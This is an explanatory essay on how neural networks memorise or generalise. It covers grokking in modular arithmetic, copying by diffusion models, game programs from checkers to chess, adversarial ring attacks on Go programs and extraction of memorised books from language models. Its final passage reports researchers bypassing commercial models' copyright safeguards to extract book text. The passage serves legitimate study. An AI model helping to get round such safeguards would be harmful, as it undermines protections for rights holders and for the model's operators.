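A preference for simple rules can also make a learner choose the wrong rule. Suppose all the spam in a training set, and nothing else, arrived at night. "Arrived at night" is a simpler rule than any list of suspicious words, and it will also work on other e-mails from the same collection, but it will fail on spam sent in the morning. Researchers call such a rule a *shortcut*, and they call data *out of distribution* if it comes from a different source or range than the training examples.

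*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems deserve suspicion. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve, and engineers have worked on it for decades, so a very simple rule that appears to do it probably relies on some quirk of the data. The paper therefore proposes using a small network, which can learn only simple rules, to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

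Coherent gradients make the problem worse, because every training example's gradient reinforces a shortcut that works for all of them. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy example, the sixth input matched the answer every time. Suppose that in a new setting the sixth input has the opposite sign from the answer, so the test inputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, and the correct answer is still −1. The trained learner outputs 0.8, whereas one that had only memorised the four training examples would output 0, which is closer to −1.

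## When training moves between memorising and generalising

Some networks memorise their training set first and find a general rule much later, while others generalise first and then begin to memorise. Researchers have seen both patterns by testing networks throughout training, since the scores of a finished network do not show the order in which it learned.

### A late rise in accuracy

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the first pattern in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about which numbers are close together.

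The most striking example in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* is a network trained on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half. The paper calls this late, often sudden improvement *grokking*.

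In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied addition modulo 113, which has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. They trained a transformer on a random 30 per cent, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training set before rising to nearly 100 per cent.

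This network was large enough to store every answer without finding a rule. A table of all 12,769 answers takes up about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The network's layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters, which could hold the table twice even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the lowest rate measured for such models. But 70 per cent of the answers were missing from its training data, so it had to generalise to get those right.

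Grokking typically occurs when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, Power and colleagues saw training and test accuracy rise closer together. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, they trained networks on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations. In that range, each percentage point less data made generalising take 40 to 50 per cent longer, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. On some tasks, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

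### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. It uses the following method, illustrated here with 100 + 50.

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** The number *a* becomes the angle 360° × *ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number. With *k* = 1, 100 lies at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle.
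2. **Add the angles.** The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it combines them using two trigonometric identities: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The sum is 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the circle takes care of starting again after 112.
3. **Read off the answer.** The network scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between the sum's angle and the angle of *c*. The cosine is largest when the two coincide, which happens at 37.

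With one circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore repeats the calculation with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 places away from it, score about 2.6.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance, so the network evidently relies on this method.

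*Grokking* had already pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication uses this method, adding the exponents on circles.

More than one rule fits the sums in modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for this task.

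### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. They measured the network's error with only the five key frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed steadily well before test accuracy rose.

They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the circular method while the memorised answers are still in place. In the last phase, *cleanup*, weight decay (the pull of parameters towards zero) removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the network has learned the rule. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, noise from the memorised solution drowns out the general one.

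A simple calculation shows how gradual changes can produce a jump. Suppose that for an unseen pair, the rule adds a fixed amount to the right answer's score, while the memorised part adds normally distributed random noise to all 113 scores. If the rule's contribution equals the typical size of the noise, the right answer scores highest about 8 per cent of the time. This rises to 31 per cent when the contribution is twice the size of the noise, and to 91 per cent when it is four times the size. The noise shrinks during cleanup, so the ratio of the rule's contribution to the noise can rise quickly even if the rule itself hardly changes.

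### When memorising costs more than a rule

Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest that training replaces memorisation with the rule, even after the network gets every training pair right, because the rule produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The network memorises first because it learns to do so faster, but weight decay penalises large weights and so gradually shifts the network from memorising to using the rule.

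Memorising requires more resources with every training example, while the rule requires the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose the rule requires 100 units and memorising requires 0.05 units per example. The two requirements are then equal at 2,000 examples, which is called the *critical dataset size*. Above that size, the rule requires fewer resources than memorising.

Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this account and confirmed them in experiments.

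- **Costs.** Memorising should need larger weights as the dataset grows, while the rule should not. They isolated memorising by training networks on random labels.
- **Ungrokking.** If a network that has found the rule continues training on a set below the critical size, it should go back to memorising, and its test accuracy should fall.
- **Weight decay.** Changing the strength of weight decay should not move the critical size, because it multiplies both costs by the same factor.
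- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size neither solution has much of an advantage, so some networks should end up with a mixture and only partial test accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these results because it shows that a network that has found the right rule can lose it with further training. Long training therefore does not always lead towards better rules.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks can generalise without it. The network of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without regularisation, but the one in Power and colleagues' million-step example generalised without weight decay, which they left out to show how late generalising can begin. Weight decay still clearly helps networks to find the rule. In Power and colleagues' other experiments, adding it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

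*Omnigrok* (2022) also links grokking to the size of the weights. It argues that networks with large weights can fit the training data without generalising, and are then slow to reach the smaller weights where test error is low. It found grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecular data too, although the effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic and required a somewhat unusual training set-up.

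### How large a model must be to memorise first

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that a model can have enough capacity to memorise its training set and still not grok. It trained small transformers on half of the equations in modular division, and some generalised without delay even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise those equations.

The study therefore timed the two processes separately. The generalising time is the number of passes through the data a model needs to get 99 per cent of the held-out equations right. The memorising time is the number of passes the same model needs to fit an equal number of random labels. Small models generalise faster than they memorise. Both times fall as models grow, but the memorising time falls more steeply at first, and grokking begins at roughly the size where memorising becomes faster.

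The study compared predicted and observed sizes for ten prime moduli from 97 to 139. The predicted sizes were in almost the same order as the observed ones, but were typically 48 per cent too high.

The formulas fitted to these times give a surprising result for larger models. The memorising time depends on the share *f* of a model's capacity that the labels would fill:

memorising time = 2.94 × e^(15.5*f*).

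As a model grows, *f* approaches zero and the memorising time levels off at about three passes. The generalising time keeps falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters, so it eventually becomes the shorter of the two again. For a modulus of 113, the formulas imply that models memorise first only if they have about 240,000 to 5 million parameters.

A larger modulus means more training equations, which narrows this range. The formulas predict that above a modulus of about 168, no model would grok consistently. Tests on larger primes roughly matched this prediction. There were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but at 193, 197 and 199 no model size memorised first in all ten runs.

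These formulas describe one family of small models and need new constants for each training setting. The generalising time is also hard to isolate because a model may be memorising at the same time.

### Image generators that memorise late

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it a little at a time. It learns to do this by estimating the random noise that has been added to training images.

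The model is useful only if it falls short of the lowest possible error on this training task. If the training set contains 1,000 images, the estimate with the lowest training error always treats the noisy picture as one of those 1,000 plus noise, so a network that learned this estimate exactly would generate only copies.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is step 300,000 for 1,000 images and step 3 million for 10,000. By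 these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its image quality stopped improving.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even when networks trained on the whole set at every step. After a given number of steps, every network had processed each of its images equally often. Seeing each image less often in larger sets therefore did not explain the delay.

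A better explanation is that the network learns what the images share, such as where eyes and mouths go, from all of them, as with Chatterjee and Zielinski's coherent gradients. The details needed to reproduce one particular photograph matter only for noisy pictures very close to it, so they account for about 1/*n* of the training signal from *n* images. Doubling the training set halves the training signal towards each photograph and doubles the time the network takes to memorise. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) derive this proportional delay for learners with a fixed measure of similarity in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, and also find it in larger image models and in diffusion models for text.

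Favero and colleagues also trained two networks on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common, and had both generate images from the same starting noise. Early in training, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Once they began to memorise, their images diverged and each network's output moved towards its own training set.

Many of the early faces were flawed, since a network can learn some regularities and miss others. To study this, Favero and colleagues used an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into two others, level by level, until the last level gives a visible string. With three levels, their grammar allows 262,144 strings, and learning all its rules takes about 4,096 examples. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid ones only by copying its training data, while a model trained on 16,384 first produced new valid strings and later began to copy.

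A model trained on 1,024 examples from a five-level grammar learned only the lower-level rules. It generated strings whose neighbouring symbols fitted together but which broke the rules for the whole string. Its strings became fully consistent only when it started copying training examples, so full consistency was a sign of memorising in this model.

### The same order in small language models

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, report a similar shift in transformers that predict the next word. They invented a language with 60 words in six categories. Each sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from the sixth category at the beginning or end. The models trained on half of the 2 million possible sentences, and no combination of words from A to E in the test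 set appeared in training.

Wang and colleagues measured in bits how much the models had learned. Encoding a sentence takes 35.4 bits with no knowledge of the language and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. A model that encodes training sentences in fewer than 20.9 bits must have memorised something about them.

At first, the models improved equally on training sentences and new ones. Later, the largest model went below 20.9 bits on its training sentences and became much worse on new ones. A medium-sized model did the same to a lesser degree, and the smallest stayed close to the level of the grammar.

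The possible savings help to explain the order. Learning the grammar saves 14.5 bits per sentence. Memorising which half of the sentences appeared in training saves at most one more bit per sentence and requires about 100,000 bits of storage. Based on their layer sizes, the three models have roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 207,000 parameters. They could therefore store about 7,000, 105,000 and 750,000 bits, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The smallest model could not have memorised the sentences, the middle one could only just have done so, and the largest had plenty of room.

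Wang and colleagues used a second language to examine how the models represent words internally, with each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Early in training, points between the known words of a category also behaved like members of that category, so the model had learned about the region as a whole. In the largest model, this structure later broke down, until the model no longer predicted the right kind of next word even from the centre of a category. The change was gradual, with no clear boundary between generalising and memorising.

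Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Morris and colleagues, whose models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. The two results may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues mainly compared training sets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model over time. Wang and colleagues also trained tiny models on invented languages for a very long time, without weight decay or dropout, which can discourage memorising.

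### What decides the order

The type of network does not determine whether memorising or generalising comes first. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained to add using images of numbers. Like the transformers, it grokked, and it used the same trigonometric identities. A model can infer little about other sums from a few examples until it represents the numbers as points on a circle, whereas it can learn a good deal about new faces from just a few.

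Giving a network the circular arrangement of numbers in advance can remove the delay before it generalises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* cites a demonstration by Adam Pearce and colleagues in which a network with this arrangement fixed generalised immediately. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also made a network generalise sooner, by limiting its ability to memorise.

The amount of data has the most consistent effect. More examples make memorising slower or harder, while the rule to be learned stays the same. The effect of capacity is less simple. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that wider diffusion models needed larger training sets before they stopped copying. Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks generalised and memorised sooner by the same factor. Extra capacity may therefore do little harm if training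 stops as soon as the images are good, but it allows more copying if training continues for long.

Regularisation matters most once a network fits its training data. Weight decay can then penalise a general rule less than memorised answers, provided the dataset is above the critical size. Longer training can help or harm generalisation. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained would only have memorised its data if they had stopped early, whereas stopping early kept the image models from copying their training images. Favero and colleagues recommend training for a time proportional to the size of the training set.

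The number of possible states matters much less. The five-level grammar allows about 10¹⁶ strings, but according to the formula Favero and colleagues use, a model needs only about 12,000 of them to learn all the rules.

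## Evidence from game-playing programs

Board games are a good test of whether learners do well on states they have not seen, as the argument from size assumes, because researchers have counted the possible positions and often know what a program trained on. Since the 1950s, programs have learned checkers, backgammon, Go and chess from a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Most of them also look ahead during a game, so a program's playing strength can overstate how much it learned.

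### Two ways to learn checkers

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) directly compares memorising with generalising. Samuel's basic program looked a few moves ahead, used a formula to score the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move.

One version learned by rote. It stored positions that came up in play, along with the scores it had computed for them by looking ahead. If it later reached a stored position while looking three moves ahead, it used the stored score, which already took account of three further moves. In effect it then saw six moves ahead, and it could store that better score too. A stored position could therefore help it score other positions that led to it, which a plain lookup table does not allow.

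The program eventually stored about 53,000 positions, roughly one in 10¹⁶ of those possible in checkers. It played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game barely improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

Another version stored no positions. It scored each position by adding up 16 weighted features, such as how many moves each side had available, plus a fixed term for the number of pieces. After each of its turns, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was too low, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. It also replaced features that seemed useless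 with others from a list of 38.

After this version had played 28 games against a copy of itself, people called it a better-than-average player. It was good in the middle game and weak in the opening, and it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

The rote-learning version of Samuel's checkers program was stronger in openings and simple endings, and the generalising version was stronger in the middle game, largely because middle-game positions rarely recur. Samuel added that rote learning helps most when a move's consequences appear much later or the position calls for a specialised technique.

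One version of Samuel's checkers program stored positions, which took up about 7 million bits, while the other needed only a short list of feature weights that never grew. But Samuel had supplied the features himself, so much of the program's inductive bias came from his own knowledge of the game. He had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent features.

### Backgammon without a teacher

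Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. The network estimated the likely result from each position and chose the move with the best estimate. If it estimated a 60 per cent chance of winning and then 50 per cent a move later, training lowered its estimate for the earlier position. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the later estimate.

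In one experiment, the network's input was only the number of pieces on each point of the board. It began by playing at random, and after 200,000 games it had reached a strong intermediate level, matching Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games and used features he had designed. The network had also developed some useful features of its own.

Tesauro then added his hand-designed features to the input, which produced TD-Gammon. Version 1.0 trained on 300,000 games and lost by only 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games and finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games. Part of the improvement came from search, because versions 2.0 and later also considered the opponent's replies.

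A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, so 1.5 million games contain about 80 million positions, or less than one in a trillion of the total. The dice also limit how often games repeat, even if both players always make the same choice after the same rolls. The first six turns alone have 21⁶, or about 86 million, possible sequences of rolls. TD-Gammon therefore had to play most of each game in positions that were new to it.

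### How little of Go a program needs to see

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games or hand-designed features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search uses both outputs to explore promising lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network guides a better search in the next round of games.

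The first training run took three days and produced 4.9 million games. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, which is at most 1.4 billion different positions, or about one in 10¹⁶¹ of the legal positions in Go. The searches explored about 4 trillion positions, assuming 1,600 simulations per move and a generous 500 moves per game, which is still less than one in 10¹⁵⁷.

After this run, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Exact repeats of earlier games cannot explain this result, because even professional games, which follow popular openings, typically become unique by about move 12.

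### What search adds during a game

Players' strengths are usually given as *Elo* ratings. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days. With this network and five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. When it skipped the search and played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055.

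Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network's rating was still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The network therefore generalised well enough to play Go at a high level without search, but most of the program's superhuman margin depended on searching during the game.

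Search still depends on the network's ability to generalise, because it soon reaches positions that are also new to the network and uses the network's estimates for them. Looking further ahead can correct some bad estimates, so the full program's results make the network look more reliable than it is.

The gap is smaller in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

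| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used to label its training data | – | 2,711 |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela scored each position they could reach in one move and chose the move with the best score. Adding a search of 400 simulations raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93 per cent against the versions without search. These ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings, and the programs also searched for different lengths of time.

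### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's skill a network could learn without looking ahead. They extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates.

They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, sorted into 128 levels from certain loss to certain win. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there.

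Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

Search also helped the program a little. In clearly won positions, the program sometimes switched between several winning plans and failed to finish the game. So if its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. This affects the rating, but Stockfish chose moves only in positions that the network had already judged to be winning.

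The test positions came from 1,000 games played in a different month, and 14.7 per cent of the positions also appeared in the training set, mostly as openings. A lookup table of the whole training set could therefore supply Stockfish's move for at most 14.7 per cent of test positions and guess it for about one in 30 of the rest, for a total of about 18 per cent. A much smaller transformer, with 9 million parameters and trained on a tenth of the games, chose Stockfish's move in 63 per cent of test positions.

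Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions in the 10,000 chess puzzles appeared in training, so a lookup table could find the first move in fewer than 5 per cent of the puzzles. The large transformer found the whole solution in 95.4 per cent.

Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data. When they instead let common positions appear as often as they do in real games, the share of puzzles the smaller network solved fell from 83 to 50 per cent. As with the frequent checkers endings that misdirected AlphaZero's training, repeating common positions took up training that the network needed on other positions.

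### Whether the network could store its training set

The network's limited storage capacity is separate evidence against memorisation. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, its 270 million parameters can hold about 10⁹ bits. Identifying one of the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions takes about 148 bits. Even if it stored no answers, the network could therefore list at most 6.6 million positions, or 1.2 per cent of its training set.

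This comparison unfairly favours the argument from size, though, because a network can memorise answers without storing the positions they belong to, just as small Inception memorised labels without storing the photographs. A fairer comparison counts only the answers. Choosing one of 30 legal moves takes about 4.9 bits, so the best moves for all 530 million positions would need 2.6 billion bits if they followed no pattern. The network could hold about 37 per cent of them.

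The network trained on 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances, each assigned to one of 128 levels. If the levels were equally common and the estimates had no pattern, each estimate would take 7 bits, and the network could store less than 1 per cent of them. The real estimates take fewer bits because some levels are much more common than others.

Both calculations assume that a rate measured on small text models also holds for a chess network about 40 times larger than the biggest of them. The true figure is probably lower, because models memorise less when data is repeated fewer times. The text models were trained on each string about 2,000 times, while the chess network was trained on its data fewer than three times. Other small transformers stored only 0.78 bits per parameter when trained on random labels. At that rate, the chess network could hold 8 per cent of the best moves.

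Networks can still memorise smaller datasets. With only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. This did not happen with 100,000 games.

### Boards unlike any in training

Almost every middle-game position is new, but most look much like positions from other games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network on positions unlike those in its training data. They trained a transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing every position that could arise only through promotion, such as one where White has three queens or where one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network was free to choose illegal moves.

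| Test boards | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with the removed combinations of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

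The network could evidently apply what it learned about how pieces move to boards it had no examples of. On the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves involved *pinned* pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king from attack. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 cases where a piece was pinned.

The network's ability to choose good moves carried over less well, although the last column exaggerates the drop. Several first moves are about equally good in a shuffled starting position, so a move that differs from Stockfish's need not be a mistake. The network's move was among Stockfish's top three 52 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for a random choice among 20 legal moves.

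On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten moves only 13.8 per cent of the time. White probably has around 70 legal moves on such boards, so choosing a legal move at random would do about as well. By this measure, the network generalised the rules but not the strategy.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, against a version of Stockfish adapted for the variant. Black wins at Horde by capturing all of White's pieces, a goal the network had never trained for, yet the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and only 31 as White. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, which may be why it still worked in Horde.

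### Legal moves and a map of the board

A network that makes legal moves might keep track of the board, or it might rely on many separate rules of thumb. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a representation of the board in a network trained on Othello. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip lines of enemy discs that they enclose. The network, a transformer called Othello-GPT, was trained on lists of moves from 20 million random games and learned to predict a legal next move without being given the board or the rules.

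Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. On games from the missing quarter, this copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some of those positions may also arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves were new to the model.

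The researchers then trained a small second network, called a *probe*, to read the contents of each square from the numbers inside Othello-GPT. It misread about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent when it read from an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour. Othello-GPT's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used this record of the board to choose moves.

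Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that valid moves alone are much weaker evidence. In Connect Four, for example, a program that picks columns at random rarely makes an illegal move until columns start to fill up, even though it ignores every disc on the board.

They therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should recognise continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

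The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The trained transformers almost always gave a valid next turn and usually found a valid route to the destination. But those trained on direct routes did badly on the stricter tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that best fitted one model's routes, the map included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets.

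The faulty map made little difference on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced a random detour at about one turn in a hundred, the proportion of one model's routes that were valid fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. The model could complete new journeys that resembled its training data, but often could not recover after leaving a typical route.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models. The one trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Likewise, the taxi model trained on random walks had a more accurate map than those trained on direct routes. Skilled players and drivers avoid most options, so their records contain less information about where those options lead.

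### Rings of stones that defeat Go programs

A program can be very strong overall and still play badly in some positions, even if it also searches. KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat it, which won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

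The attacker wins with a specific tactic rather than by being better at Go in general. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses all those stones at once. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

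More search makes the attack harder but does not stop it. The attacker could still win when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move.

Nobody has established exactly why rings cause this error. One possible explanation is that the network miscounts liberties, the empty points that a string of stones needs to avoid capture. A convolutional network has to build its estimate of a string's liberties from neighbouring patches of the board. In a ring, information passed from stone to stone can return to its starting point, so the network may count the same liberties more than once. This way of counting would work on nearly all ordinary strings, which do not form rings.

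KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved networks by training new attackers against them.

| KataGo network | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May network had trained on positions from the attacker that beat the December one, but a further attacker beat it with a larger, oblong ring. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made attacks harder, though the networks also differed in other ways. The new attacks used different shapes inside the ring, which make little difference to the best play and are easy for people to handle. KataGo had evidently learned to deal with particular kinds of ring without fully learning the general rule.

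The same study tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different architecture. Newly trained attackers beat those programs too.

Ordinary games do little to correct such an error in a program. If a ring decides one game in 100,000, losing all of those games would lower the program's score by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and a test of 1,000 random games would have a 99 per cent chance of including none of them. But an opponent who can create a ring on purpose can use the same error to win most games.

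## Evidence from language models

Researchers who test a chess network can often check each test position against the games it was trained on. Language models are trained on trillions of tokens of text, which the companies that sell them mostly do not publish. A high test score may therefore come from questions that were in the training data, and outsiders often have no direct way to check.

*Membership inference* is an indirect way to measure memorisation by working out whether a passage was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. Morris and colleagues extrapolate from small models to predict that this cannot work reliably for an average passage, because most modern language models train on too much text.

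Memorisation is easier to recognise when the copied passage is long. At one bit per character, the rate Shieber assumed, even a model that predicts English as well as possible would give a typical new passage of 50 tokens (about 200 characters) a probability of about one in 10⁶⁰. Because there are so many possible texts, a long word-for-word copy is strong evidence of memorisation, and success on new texts is evidence of generalisation.

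### Whole books in open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for 200 books in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models trained on.

Cooper and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it falls quickly with length. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent produces all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in 1,000, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the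 test every ten characters and measured how much of each book the memorised passages covered.

The table shows the percentage coverage of two novels at a stricter threshold of one in 100. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 0.38 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.34 |

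Most models had memorised very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3. Yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, so a model with a low average may still have memorised a particular book.

To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on text the models could not have memorised, such as a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in the novel had a probability as high as one in 10¹⁵.

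Researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write out the entire first Harry Potter book, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they added the next chapter heading and let it continue. The result matched the 304-page original almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

A book the length of *The Great Gatsby* would fill about a millionth of such a model's capacity, assuming one bit per character and 3.6 bits per parameter.

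Repetition probably explains much of the difference between books. Popular books and famous quotations appear in many places online. Models from different companies had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely copied quotations. Training choices must matter too, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B, a model of similar size, had memorised 3.9 per cent.

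### Books from commercial models

Commercial models usually have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, bypassing the safeguards where necessary. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

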